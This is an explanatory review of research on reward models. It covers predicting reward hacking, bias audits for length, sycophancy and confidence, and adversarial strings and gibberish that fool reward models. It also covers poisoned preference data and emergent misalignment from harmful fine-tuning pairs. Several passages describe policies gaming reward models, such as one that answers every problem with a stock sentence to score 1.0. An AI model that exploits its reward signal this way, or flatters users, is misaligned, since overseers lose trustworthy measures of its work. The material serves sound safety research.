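*CRITICHACK* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, October 2026) tested the prediction against full reinforcement learning. In one simulated task, a robot had to open the middle drawer. A reward model called Robometer scored images of each attempt, while the simulator recorded which drawer actually opened.

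Training against Robometer raised the robot's success rate by 10.2 percentage points, from 17.2%, but it also raised the rate of opening the wrong drawer by 10.9 points, from 14.1%. When Luo and colleagues instead rewarded the robot for opening the correct drawer, as determined by the simulator, success rose by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures rose by only 1.6 points, which is within the margin of error.

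Robometer's scores averaged 0.64 for successes and 0.61 for wrong-drawer failures, against 0.32 for all attempts, so the formula predicts that both will become more common. The usual checks would have missed this problem, because success improved and Robometer separated successes from failures well overall. The separation was good because most failures achieved little and scored low.

In a second task, the robot had to stack a red target cube instead of a decoy. The starting policy chose a cube by its position, so stacking the decoy mainly replaced stacking the target. Luo and colleagues therefore compared the decoy's average score with the target's, not with the average of all attempts. Before training, they predicted that decoy stacks would become more common in only one of three layouts. The share of decoy stacks rose from 20% to 69% in that layout and fell from 18% to zero in the other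 two.

The table shows five of the nine studies. For the "re-rendered" versions, Luo and colleagues put every object not named in the instruction back in its starting place and scored the images again, so that moving the wrong object earned no reward.

| Task and reward | Wrong-object mean score | Comparison mean score | Prediction | Wrong-object rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drawer, Robometer | 0.61 | 0.32 | Rise | 14% → 25% |
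| Drawer, RoboReward-8B | 0.95 | 0.79 | Rise | 14% → 26% |
| Drawer, re-rendered Robometer | 0.19 | 0.27 | No rise | 14% → 16% |
| Stacking, Robometer | 0.67 | 0.55 | Rise | 20% → 69% |
| Stacking, re-rendered Robometer | 0.01 | 0.55 | No rise | 20% → 0% |

The prediction held in all nine studies. Luo and colleagues made it before training in seven of them, and the first row is one of the other two. The effect also appeared on a physical robot, which opened the wrong drawer in 8.3% of 120 trials before training, 24.2% after training against Robometer, and 10.0% after training on the simulator's signal.

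This is strong evidence that the formula predicts the direction of change, although it comes from only two tasks. The formula is less reliable at predicting the size of the change under full reinforcement learning. Using it also requires judging which outcomes compete, which in the stacking task depended on knowing how the policy chose a cube.

### Do the assumptions fit language models?

None of these results is guaranteed to hold for language models as developers train them, because each relies on assumptions that real training doesn't meet. Skalse and colleagues assume a finite environment that the agent can fully observe, as do Karwowski and colleagues. Shapira and colleagues assume unlimited preference data and a policy that reaches the exact optimum.

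Skalse replies that reinforcement learning is a type of problem as well as a set of algorithms, and that the theory concerns the problem. The theory covers nearly any series of decisions made in pursuit of a goal, however the system learned to make them. Skalse compares it to game theory, which helps explain conflicts between people who have never calculated an equilibrium. Aouad and colleagues also derived a formula from an unrealistic model that fitted their measurements well, which is some evidence that such models can be useful.

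This reply is more convincing for predictions than for guarantees, because a prediction can be accurate even if its assumptions are only roughly true, while a guarantee holds only if they are true. The guarantees also depend on quantities that are hard to measure, such as the angle or correlation between the proxy and the true reward. Measuring these accurately would require already knowing a good deal about the true reward.

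The covariance formula needs only a sample of the starting policy's responses, their scores and a label for the suspected feature. But someone has to suspect the feature first, and it has to appear in the sample. Luo and colleagues used between 120 and 512 attempts for each check. A failure that occurs once in 10 million responses would almost certainly be absent from a sample that small, even if strong optimization could later make it common.

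## Auditing what reward models wrongly reward

Auditors look for features that a reward model wrongly rewards by querying it. They change one feature of a response, or search through many responses, and see how the scores differ.

An audit needs no policy, so a developer can do one before policy training starts. It can also show what caused a high score, because the auditor can change one feature of a response and hold the rest fixed, as Wu and colleagues did with the paraphrases and typos in reWordBench. A curve of gold reward against KL shows that something went wrong but doesn't identify the cause. Developers may use the same reward model for RLHF, best-of-n sampling and data filtering, so fixing a fault in it helps with all three.

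### Tests for known biases

*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models for biases, most of which developers have known about for years. Three of the models were versions of Skywork-Reward-V2, including the 8-billion-parameter one that leads RewardBench 2. The fourth came from the team behind that benchmark, and the fifth was an older, much smaller model from the open-source project OpenAssistant.

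The length test used school mathematics problems. For each problem, the researchers had a wrong answer, a correct answer of about the same length, and a padded version of the correct answer with nearly three times as many words. A reward model without a length bias should pick the correct answer over the wrong one equally often whether or not the correct answer is padded.

The older model picked the correct answer 49.5% of the time at normal length and 83.7% of the time when the correct answer was padded. It could not distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones and mostly chose the longer text. The four newer models were biased against longer answers. The worst of them fell from 81.2% to 56.2% when the correct answer was padded. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for long answers, and Fein and colleagues think this went too far.

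| Bias | Test | Result | After a linear correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Pad the correct answer | Accuracy changes by −25 to −8 points in the newer models and +34 in the older one | −6 to −3 points, and +1 |
| Overconfidence | Begin the correct answer with "I'm not entirely sure" | Accuracy falls by 9 to 31 points, 22.6 on average | Falls by less than 2 points, or rises |
| Answer order | List the correct option first or last in a mathematics question | Accuracy differs by 4 to 37 points | Differs by 2 to 19 points |
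| Sycophancy | Have the user suggest a wrong answer | The model favours the wrong answer 24% to 63% of the time | Mixed, with a loss of useful agreement |
| Model-specific style | Correlate scores with how typical a response is of one language model | Average strength of about 0.1, and up to 0.4 for some language models | None proposed |

When both answers were wrong, the reward models should have favoured the one that admitted doubt, but they favoured the confident one in 19 of the 20 combinations of model and dataset, often more than 90% of the time. A policy trained on such scores would learn to sound confident whether or not it was right.

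In the sycophancy test, Fein and colleagues kept only questions that the reward model got right when the user offered no opinion, which excludes cases where deferring to the user might be sensible. The old OpenAssistant model agreed with a wrong suggestion most often (63%), followed by the RewardBench 2 team's model (58%), so a reward model can score well on a benchmark and still be sycophantic.

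The style result needs more caution. The researchers measured how likely each of ten language models was to write a given response, compared with the others, and correlated this with the reward. A correlation of 0.4 corresponds to about 16% of the variation in how the reward model ranks responses. But some language models write better answers than others, so part of the correlation could reflect quality. Fein and colleagues suggest that sensitivity to style may partly explain why reward models work better with policies from their own lineage, as Malik and colleagues found.

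### Removing a bias from the hidden state

The linear correction relies on the design of the scalar head, which computes the score as a weighted sum of the numbers in the hidden state $h$:

$$r = w \cdot h + b$$

To find the direction associated with length, Fein and colleagues averaged the hidden states of the padded answers, subtracted the average for the normal ones, and scaled the difference to length 1. Call the result $p$. They then removed the part of each hidden state that lies along $p$:

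$$h' = h - \alpha\,(p \cdot h)\,p \qquad\text{so that}\qquad r' = r - \alpha\,(p \cdot h)(w \cdot p)$$

The number α sets the strength of the correction and is usually 1. The score changes by the amount of "length" in the hidden state times the reward the head gives for it. If the head ignores length, $w \cdot p$ is zero and nothing changes. The formula also works when the bias runs the other way, because $w \cdot p$ is then negative and the correction raises the scores of long answers. (*BiasReducer* (2026) takes a related route and edits the weights $w$, leaving the rest of the model as it was.)

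Suppose the head adds 0.5 points for each unit of length and 1 point for each unit of correctness. A padded wrong answer with 4 units of length scores 2, and a short correct answer with 1 unit of correctness scores 1. Removing the length direction changes the scores to 0 and 1, which reverses the ranking.

This works only if the bias and the useful signal lie in different directions. Length and hedging mostly meet that condition, and answer order does in some models, but agreement with the user does not. On one set of questions, the correction mostly made an 8-billion-parameter Skywork model ignore the user's suggestions, including correct ones. The rate at which it accepted wrong suggestions fell from 36.5% to 16.0%, but when it would have been wrong without help, its rate of accepting a correct suggestion also fell, from 57.0% to 16.8%.

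The strength of a correction also matters. Fein and colleagues tested whether reward models favour high-confidence labels on correct answers and low-confidence labels on wrong ones. A full correction raised the correlation between confidence and correctness from 0.18 to 0.39 in one Skywork model, but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 in another whose confidence was initially more informative.

The length, order and hedging corrections together slightly lowered average accuracy on ordinary comparisons, from 70.1% to 69.3% on RewardBench 2. The statistical test rules out only a loss of 5 points or more, about the gap between first and fifth place on the leaderboard. In best-of-64 sampling on mathematics problems, the length correction almost eliminated the link between length and score. Accuracy rose slightly, from 62.1% to 62.8%, even though the length bias had looked large in the controlled test.

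Removing one bias can also make another worse. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth (2026) trained a policy with a penalty on long responses. The responses got shorter, but the policy became overconfident and less accurate on open-ended questions. Lamparth also proves that a successful repair, an overcorrection and a shift to another bias can have identical scores on every metric computed from the audit's own responses, even if the auditor knows the true reward of each one. The auditor can then tell them apart only from the responses that a policy writes after training on the repaired reward.

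### Scoring every one-word answer

Controlled tests cover only biases that someone has already named. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) avoided choosing examples by scoring every token in a model's vocabulary as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" They did this for ten leading open reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, scoring about 128,000 or 256,000 answers per model.

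The models' scores differed a good deal, even between two models from the same developer. One gave its highest scores to "love", "wonder" and the obscure coinage "sonder", and the other to "freedom", "life" and "opportunity". The first gave its lowest scores to slurs and words for violence, and the second mainly to fragments of computer code.

Christian and colleagues compared reward models with people using data from EloEverything, a website where visitors choose between pairs of things taken from Wikipedia. The data included 1.8 million choices from about 12,500 users, covering more than 7,000 items. The average rank correlation between two reward models was 0.55, which means they ordered about 78% of pairs the same way. The average between a reward model and the human ranking was 0.29, or about 65% of pairs, where guessing gives 50%. Five of the models ranked "Unconditional love" first,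 and one ranked "Sports bra" first.

A developer who treats high-ranking reward models as interchangeable is therefore unknowingly making a choice about values. The models' RewardBench rankings explained most of the pattern of agreement between them, but their base models also explained some of it. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) follows up on the link to base models.

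#### Best and worst

Christian and colleagues then replaced "greatest" in the question with "best" in one version and "worst" in another. Some words scored badly as answers to both questions, and a few, such as "sonder" and "depends", scored well on both, so the two sets of scores were not simply opposites.

When the question used "best", nine of the ten models distinguished more sharply between degrees of positive feeling than of negative feeling. With "worst", five models showed the reverse. Christian and colleagues compare this to framing effects in people, who attend more to an option's merits when choosing and to its faults when rejecting. They worry that asking labellers which response is better, and never which is worse, leaves reward models insensitive to differences between harmful responses. A simpler explanation is that each question makes either the positive or the negative words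 relevant, and a good reward model should draw finer distinctions among the relevant words.

Common words also tended to score higher than rare ones. After the researchers adjusted for how positive each word was, the effect remained in eight models for "worst", five for "greatest" and two for "best". This effect is harder to defend than the framing effect, because how common a word is has nothing to do with whether it is a good answer.

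#### Identity groups

The most troubling result is that the reward models scored some names for groups of people very low. The human visitors ranked "Black people" about 203rd, while the reward models ranked it 6,591st on average. One model gave "homosexuals" one of the lowest scores in its vocabulary as an answer to the "greatest thing" question.

Christian and colleagues suspect that training for harmlessness is responsible. Such terms appear often in the abusive responses that labellers reject and seldom in the ones they choose, so a reward model may learn to penalize the term instead of the abuse. They could not test this because the developers had not documented the training data well enough. "Jews" was among the lowest-scoring short answers to both the "greatest" and the "worst" question, which fits this explanation. The low scores on both questions suggest that the model penalizes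 any mention of the group, since a model that had learned hostility to the group would presumably have scored the word highly as the worst thing ever.

It is unclear how much this affects a policy. People rarely ask for one-word answers to such broad questions, and a longer answer gives the reward model context that a single word lacks. The visitors to EloEverything were also not a representative sample, and they saw pictures alongside the names. The rankings are better evidence that the reward models differ from one another than that any of them is wrong about a particular item.

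### Explaining scores and checking the explanations

A different kind of audit works out which features account for the scores a reward model gives to ordinary responses. *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to a public Anthropic dataset of 160,800 preference pairs about helpfulness and harmlessness. GPT-4 Turbo labelled the responses for 19 features, such as harmlessness, eloquence and positive tone. The researchers then used regression to estimate how many points each feature added to the score with the other features held constant.

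They compared two small OpenAssistant reward models, only one of which had trained on this dataset. The model without this training scored a harmless response 0.85 points lower than a harmful one, while the model with it scored the harmless response 2.09 points higher. The bonus for eloquence was also smaller in the trained model, at 0.81 points compared with 1.40. So the training taught the model roughly what Anthropic's labellers were asked to judge, though the model still gave a sizeable reward for style.

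Even so, the trained model disagreed with the human label on 26% of the dataset's own pairs. On 8% of all pairs, it was wrong where the model without this training had been right.

Many of these may not be errors by the reward model. GPT-4 Turbo found no difference in helpfulness or harmlessness between the two responses in 73% of pairs. When it preferred one, it agreed with the human label in 86% of the pairs that both reward models got right, but in only 34% of those that both got wrong. Either some labels are poor or the language models share a mistake, and we can't tell which from the dataset alone. The feature labels are also uncertain, since Revel and colleagues found that some of them changed when a different language model did the labelling.

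A regression can also attribute an effect to a feature that only correlates with the real cause. Revel and colleagues therefore had a language model rewrite 1% of the pairs in a different tone while keeping the meaning. Accuracy fell by 3 points. The odds of a new error rose by 13% when the preferred response became less positive in tone, and by 12% when the rejected one became more positive. Changes in eloquence had no significant effect.

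#### Training a model to explain the scores

In *RewardExplainer*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to propose reasons why a reward model scored one of two responses higher, such as that it restates the user's situation. Another language model then adds the proposed feature to the lower-scoring response and removes it from the higher-scoring one, changing as little else as possible. An explanation passes only if adding the feature raises the score and removing it lowers the score. The researchers then trained the explainer with DPO on preference pairs of passing and failing explanations.

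The trained explainers passed both checks 38% to 48% of the time across three reward models. GPT-4o without this training passed 35% to 38% of the time, and an earlier method that chose from a fixed list of features passed 19% to 23%. More than half of the trained explainers' explanations therefore failed at least one check, although clumsy edits may have caused some of these failures.

The same explanations let a judge predict which response the reward model had scored higher 82% to 92% of the time. An explanation can therefore predict a reward model's choice without identifying its cause, and only the edits test for the cause.

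From 50 pairs scored by one 7-billion-parameter reward model, He and colleagues identified six features that could raise a score without improving the answer:

- padding
- polished or technical wording
- repeating the user's own details
- mentioning related topics nobody asked about
- more forceful wording
- precise-looking statements of uncertainty

The last of these may contrast with the result on hedging. "I'm not entirely sure" lowered scores in the models Fein and colleagues tested, while "with roughly 80–90% confidence" may raise them in this one. The results aren't directly comparable because the reward models are different, but a single test for "uncertainty" could easily miss the difference between the two phrasings.

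He and colleagues then added such features to rejected responses and retrained three reward models to keep rejecting those responses. They also retrained copies of the models on the same amount of ordinary preference data, a control that many repair studies lack.

| Reward model | RewardHackBench: before | Ordinary data | Targeted data | JudgeBiasBench: before | Ordinary data | Targeted data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
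| FsfairX-LLaMA3 | 70.2 | 74.8 | 77.8 | 62.6 | 65.1 | 70.4 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 70.2 | 76.2 | 78.7 | 69.0 | 70.1 | 74.5 |
| Skywork-V2-Qwen3-1.7B | 76.9 | 77.6 | 78.0 | 75.8 | 76.4 | 76.6 |

On RewardHackBench, which tests resistance to common hacks, ordinary data produced 60% to 70% of the improvement. The targeted data made more difference on JudgeBiasBench for the two weaker models. For the strongest model, the targeted data added less than half a point on either benchmark.

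### Searching for high-scoring failures

The most demanding audits use an optimizer to search for bad responses with high scores. *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (Zhang, Huo and colleagues, 2026) used reinforcement learning to train a language model to find meaningless text that a reward model would score highly. The search used only the reward model's scores, not its internals. An attack counted as a success if the gibberish outscored GPT-5's answer to the same prompt.

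| Reward model | Average score of GPT-5's answers | Average score of gibberish, two versions of the search | Success rate | Success rate of random text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 17.5 | 33.6 and 43.8 | 97.6% and 100% | 0% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 8.1 | 16.9 and 14.8 | 97.9% and 92.9% | 1% |

The first of these reward models leads RewardBench 2. Both models scored random text far below GPT-5's answers, so they do recognize most nonsense and would have passed a test that sampled it at random.

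Other searches are limited to ordinary language. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) describes one that succeeded against three leading models, whose size (27 to 340 billion parameters) was evidently not enough to protect them. One model gave high scores to responses that only repeated the prompt, and another to text without punctuation.

In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) applied increasing pressure to process reward models, which score each step of a solution. They tested two sizes of a Skywork model, which estimates the chance that a solution will succeed, and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, which looks for the first wrong step.

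Rewording a solution or changing its length hardly affected the scores, so these models seem to avoid the crude biases of older ones. They were less reliable at judging logic. Adding a false assumption to a solution lowered the Qwen model's score by 0.78 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, but the larger Skywork model's by only 0.15. Deleting the question lowered the Qwen model's score by just 0.07, so a model that checks steps for errors can apparently score them largely without using the question.

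Next, the researchers searched for short strings of text that raise the scores of flawed solutions. For the smaller Skywork model, a string found on eight competition problems raised the average score on eight unseen problems from 0.31 to 0.92. For the larger Skywork model, the best string raised the average only from 0.32 to 0.39. The search failed against the Qwen model, whose scores on the unseen problems either barely rose or fell slightly. These numbers are rough because each set had only eight problems, but a developer choosing between the three models on this evidence would have picked the Qwen model.

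### Would a trained policy find the same faults?

One objection to adversarial search is that it finds responses no real policy would write. The clearest case is the gibberish found by Zhang and colleagues, who designed their search to look outside natural language and removed the usual KL penalty.

The best gibberish outscored GPT-5's answers by about 26 points. At β = 0.1, the exact solution for RLHF would multiply the odds of such a text by e²⁶³, or about 10¹¹⁴. But if the starting policy gave each of 2,048 tokens a 1 in 10 chance, the whole text would have a probability of 10⁻²⁰⁴⁸. By this rough calculation, even a large family of similar texts would probably still be too unlikely for RLHF to produce. This is consistent with ordinary training, where *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* reports that policies optimized too far often still wrote good responses with minor quirks, such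 as too much formatting.

The objection is much weaker for the biases that Fein and colleagues measured. Policies already write long, confident and agreeable responses, so training only has to make them more common, and the covariance formula applies directly. How often the starting policy shows a fault is probably a better guide to its importance than how many points the fault adds to the reward.

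Trained policies can also find serious faults. In the last stage of their test, Tiwari and colleagues trained a policy with 1.5 billion parameters on competition problems, using the process reward model's score as the only reward. With the smaller Skywork model as the reward model, the reward rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, while accuracy never got past 3–4%. To see what the policy had learned, they reworded its solutions to unseen problems without changing the mathematics. The average score dropped from 0.64 to 0.47. The untrained policy scored 0.25, so about 43% of the gain from training came from style.

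The Qwen model did worse. Within 100 steps, the reward reached 1.0 and accuracy fell to zero, because the policy had learned to answer every problem with "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." The Qwen model penalizes only mistakes, and this sentence contains none. The search for high-scoring strings had failed on this same model, but it only added text to existing solutions, so it could not test responses that left the solution out. A failed search is therefore weak evidence that a reward model is safe to train against.

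The set-up made reward hacking likely. The policy was so small that it could solve almost none of the problems, so it had few correct solutions to learn from. A stronger policy might have improved before it began to exploit the reward model. But nobody had told this policy to attack the reward model, and the fault it found was as complete as any found in the adversarial searches.

Some evidence also suggests that repairing faults found by search helps with ordinary training. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) reports that policies stayed closer to their starting point when trained against reward models that had learned from adversarial examples. A language model judge also preferred these policies' responses to those of policies trained against the unrepaired reward model. Stronger adversarial training gave no significant further improvement.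 Part of the gain could come from extra training of any kind, as it did in the RewardExplainer experiment.

*Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) continues the audit during RLHF. The method first trains one policy to exploit a fixed reward model and a detector to recognize its exploits from the reward model's hidden states. The detector then lowers the reward for suspicious responses while the real policy trains. A policy trained only to game coding tasks also became more sycophantic, and a detector trained in one domain helped suppress exploits in others. If this transfer holds more widely, an audit need not find the exact response a policy will later write, as long as it finds an exploit that produces similar hidden states in the reward model.

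## Tracing behaviour to the base model and the training data

An audit describes the faults of one reward model, and the next model may have different ones. Researchers trace faults to their origin in the hope of finding causes that apply to other models too. A reward model's behaviour comes from its base model, its preference pairs, and the rule that turns its internal numbers into a score. Developers choose all three before training, and many reward models share them. If a fault comes from a popular base model or dataset, finding that cause explains the same fault in every reward model built from it and may predict it in future ones. Researchers can also change one of the three while holding the others fixed, which gives cleaner evidence about causes than comparing finished models from different developers.

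Early work measured unreliability without explaining it. In *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023) tested a small OpenAssistant reward model on English summaries, then translated the text into French, Spanish and German. Accuracy was 72.3% on the English originals, 70.3% with translated prompts, 65.7% with translated responses and 64.4% with both. Unfamiliar responses lowered accuracy more than unfamiliar prompts did. Even replacing the prompts with random words lowered accuracy less than expected, so the model apparently judged summaries largely without using the text they summarized.

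LeVine and colleagues also corrupted increasing shares of the words in the responses. With a little corruption, accuracy fell faster than the confidence implied by the scores, so the model was overconfident. With heavy corruption, confidence fell too, and it matched accuracy better than it had on normal text. Slightly unfamiliar responses may therefore be the most misleading, and a policy is likely to write many of them early in training. LeVine and colleagues guessed that translation did limited damage because the model had already learned to represent several languages in similar ways during pretraining. They didn't test this, but later researchers examined what reward models keep from pretraining.

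### What the base model contributes

The choice of base model affects a reward model's accuracy. *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues, 2025) compares reward models trained on the same preference data from 40 language models with 0.5 to 10 billion parameters. The best scored 3% to 14% higher on RewardBench than those built on Llama 3 models of similar size, the usual choice.

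Fine-tuning the base model before reward training also matters. A reward model built from the pretrained Llama 3.1 8B scored 72.9, while one built from a version fine-tuned on example conversations scored 84.2. The score on ordinary chat rose only from 93.9 to 95.3, but the safety score rose from 64.7 to 84.9.

A reward model can also inherit values from its base model. In Christian and colleagues' single-token search, the reward model that favoured "love" was built on Google's Gemma and the one that favoured "freedom" on Meta's Llama, although the same developer had trained both on the same preference data. Most of the same team investigated this difference in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*.

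To turn thousands of word scores into a measure of values, the researchers used a dictionary that psychologists had compiled and validated. It lists words about agency (achieving one's own goals, as in "success" and "freedom") and communion (relationships with others, as in "love" and "friends"). Ten leading reward models scored these words as answers to 54 prompts. Half were requests for the best thing in some form, and half for the worst. For each prompt and reward model, the researchers ranked the words by score and took the median rank of each category.

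When prompted for the best thing, the six Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher than the four Gemma-based ones did, and the Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed for the worst thing, as expected if the scores reflect values and not just a tendency to rank certain words highly. The differences were moderate, at about 0.4 standard deviations, and relative, since both families had more communion words than agency words among their ten highest-scoring words. The Llama-based models averaged 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words, and the Gemma-based models averaged 5 and none.

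A second dictionary, of moral terms, gave weaker evidence. Llama-based models ranked words about authority higher, and Gemma-based models ranked words about loyalty and sanctity higher. But they did so whether the prompt asked for the best thing or the worst thing, so the differences may have little to do with values.

#### Finding the same difference before reward training

If the difference comes from the base models, it should exist before anyone trains a reward model. The researchers checked how likely Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B were to answer the prompts with each word, and found the same pattern, even in the versions that had only been pretrained.

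They then described the difference between the two language models as a reward, using the same log ratio of probabilities as DPO's implicit reward, although here neither model was trained from the other. The raw ratio is a poor measure because it is often largest for nonsense that neither model would write. The researchers therefore weighted it by the word's average probability under the two models, p and q:

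$$\frac{p+q}{2}\,(\log q - \log p)$$

Suppose Gemma answers "freedom" 10% of the time and Llama 40%. The score is the average probability, 0.25, times the log ratio, 1.39, which gives 0.35. A nonsense token with probabilities of 10⁻¹⁵ and 10⁻⁹ has a log ratio ten times larger, but its score is almost zero because its average probability is so small. To check the method, the researchers fine-tuned a copy of Gemma to answer with ten words about authority, such as "obedience". Those ten words received the ten highest scores.

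In the comparison of Gemma 2 2B with Llama 3.2 3B, "Freedom" scored highest among about 85,000 tokens and "Love" scored second lowest, above only a formatting mark. "Freedom" also outscored "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama 3 models (1 to 70 billion parameters) with Gemma 2 models (2 to 27 billion), and the gap mostly grew with model size. This larger comparison covers only one prompt and two words, so it is better evidence that the difference is widespread across models than that it extends to other values.

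#### How much preference data removes

To see whether training erases the gap, the researchers trained their own reward models from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B with identical data and settings. With about 77,000 preference pairs, the gap narrowed during roughly the first third of training, then stopped. In further runs with 13,000 to 106,000 pairs, more data led to a smaller gap, and removing most of it took about 100,000 pairs. Results were similar for the two datasets the pairs came from.

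Other base models may need more data. A reward model built from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 3B favoured communion even more strongly than the Gemma one, and training on 106,000 pairs did not close its gap with either of the others. Another team's Llama and Gemma reward models still differed strikingly after more than 630,000 pairs, but that team's method deliberately preserves the base model's ability to write text, which may preserve its leanings too. The new runs trained only a small set of added weights and left the original ones fixed, so training all the weights might erase more of the base model's leanings.

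None of this establishes which family is closer to what people want. Pretraining also cannot explain the lineage effect Malik and colleagues found in PPO, because both lineages in that study came from the same pretrained Llama.

### Two ways to read a reward from one model

Reward models trained from the same base model on the same data can still differ. An explicit reward model computes its score with a scalar head, while an implicit one, as in DPO, computes it from the probabilities of the response's tokens. Benchmarks give conflicting results on which type is more accurate, but several studies have found that implicit models generalize worse.

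Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, gave both types the same base models, preference pairs and Bradley–Terry loss. Their explanation for the gap starts from what one training step does to the score of a response the model hasn't seen. To simplify the mathematics, they hold the hidden states fixed. For an explicit model, the change is proportional to

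$$h_{\text{new}} \cdot (h_{\text{chosen}} - h_{\text{rejected}})$$

where each $h$ is the hidden state at the end of a response. The score rises if the new response's hidden state is more like the chosen response's than the rejected one's. Hidden states partly encode meaning, so the lesson can spread to a response that makes the same point in different words.

An implicit model works differently because a language model keeps a separate list of weights for every token in its vocabulary. Take one-token responses, and let $\Delta U_y$ be the change in the weights for token $y$ since training began. The difference between the rewards of two tokens is

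$$r(y_1) - r(y_2) = \beta\,(\Delta U_{y_1} - \Delta U_{y_2}) \cdot h$$

where $h$ is the hidden state after the prompt. Training on "yes" over "no" changes only the weights for "yes" and "no". If "sure" and "never" do not appear in the training pairs, their weights stay as they were and the difference between their rewards stays at zero. The implicit model is then guessing, however well its hidden states capture the fact that "sure" means much the same as "yes".

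With longer responses, training can even move a paraphrase's reward in the wrong direction, because tokens that fit the same position compete for probability. Razin and colleagues trained small models to prefer four responses that agree with a statement, such as "In my view, the answer is yes", over four that disagree, such as "My judgement: no". Explicit and implicit models both learned these preferences perfectly, but on paraphrases the explicit models were right 100% of the time and the implicit ones about 2%. The wording probably made this result more extreme. Both agreeing paraphrases begin with "My", as do half of the disagreeing training responses and none of the agreeing ones, which would mislead a model that relied on tokens.

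Ordinary preference data gave a smaller gap. The table shows average accuracy for six base models with 1 to 8 billion parameters.

| Trained on | Tested on | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 chat pairs | Fresh chat pairs | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| 2,000 chat pairs | The same fresh pairs, paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| 2,000 chat pairs | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
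| 1,000 mathematics pairs | Fresh mathematics pairs | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| 1,000 mathematics pairs | RewardBench mathematics | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| 1,000 mathematics pairs | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

The implicit models did better than the explicit ones when they moved from chat to mathematics and code, which the theory doesn't explain. Part of their lead came from RewardBench's mathematics items (73.7% against 51.3%), where Wu and colleagues found that the correct answer can be identified from its formatting. On a second mathematics set, both types scored about 59%. But the implicit models also led on code, by 83.0% to 75.4%, so explicit models aren't better at every kind of generalization.

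#### Is generating harder than judging?

Other researchers had proposed a different reason for the gap. Raising an implicit model's reward for a response also raises the probability that the model writes it, so the model might have to learn to produce correct answers, which is often harder than recognizing them.

Razin and colleagues prove that an implicit reward model can learn to identify correct answers without learning to generate them reliably. It can score every correct answer at least δ above every incorrect one while the total probability of generating a correct answer grows by a factor of no more than $e^{\delta/\beta}$. With δ = 0.05 and β = 0.01, that factor is about 148. A language model that starts with a one in a trillion chance of a correct answer can therefore learn to rank every correct answer above every incorrect one and still write a correct answer less than once in 6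 billion attempts.

They also tested this on a puzzle that involves finding a route through a network that visits every point once and returns to the start. Such routes are easy to check but hard to find. On new networks, implicit models identified the valid route 99.3% of the time and explicit models 98.0%, but the implicit models failed to generate a single valid route.

Two other differences between the types did not explain the gap either. It remained when the explicit model averaged the hidden states over the whole response, and when the comparison with the starting point was removed from the implicit model's score. Razin and colleagues checked these with only one base model. Generative reward models that answered "Yes" or "No" to whether a response was correct behaved much like explicit ones. Whether the score depends on the probabilities of the response's own tokens seems to matter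 more than whether the model has a scalar head.

### Biases in the preference pairs

Some faults come from the preference pairs, and both explicit and implicit reward models learn them. *Alignment Tampering* (2026) studied a preference dataset where, in 41% of pairs, only the chosen response had a planted bias. On new prompts, an explicit reward model scored the biased response higher 76.9% of the time, and DPO's implicit reward did so 74.4% of the time.

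Labellers in open datasets chose the longer response 56–63% of the time, according to figures quoted in *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026), and reward models turn this mild imbalance into a strong link between length and score. Wang et al. estimate which training pairs are responsible for the link. They sample many slightly altered copies of a trained reward model and check whether the copies that fit a given pair better also do better on RM-Bench's hard items, where the wrong answer has the more elaborate style. If so, they give that pair more weight and train a new reward model from scratch.

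For a reward model built from Gemma 2 9B, this raised accuracy on the hard items from 42.4% to 56.6% and lowered it from 87.6% to 73.6% on the easy ones, where style points to the right answer. Overall accuracy hardly changed. The new model relied less on style but was no better at telling right from wrong, and it lost 1.4 points on RewardBench 2. (The hard items also helped to set the weights, so they are not an independent test.)

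The weights computed for the 9-billion-parameter model also reduced the bias in Gemma models with 2 and 27 billion parameters, and partly in Llama 3.1 8B. This is good evidence that much of the style bias comes from the data. The partial transfer to Llama suggests that the base model also affects how strongly a reward model responds to the same pairs.

### A thousand harmful pairs

Fine-tuning a language model on a small amount of one narrow kind of harmful output, such as insecure code, can also make it behave badly on unrelated questions. This effect is called emergent misalignment. Puri and Prakash (2026), in *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, looked for it in two 8-billion-parameter versions of Skywork-Reward-V2, including the Llama-based one that led RewardBench 2.

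They fine-tuned each on 1,000 pairs about either medicine or personal finance. In each pair, the response labelled better gave plausible but harmful advice, and the other gave sound advice. One prompt came from the parent of a two-year-old who had just had a first seizure. The "better" response said there was usually no need for emergency care, and the other said a doctor should see the child that day. The test used 799 new pairs across eight domains, written by a different language model so that a shared writing style could not explain the result.

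At first, neither reward model favoured the harmful response in any of the test pairs. After medical training, the Llama-based model favoured it in 87.6% of pairs and the Qwen-based model in 91.5%. After financial training, the figures were 97.6% and 95.7%. Medical training transferred least to relationship advice, where the Llama-based model favoured the harmful response in 55% of pairs, and the rate reached 100% for home safety.

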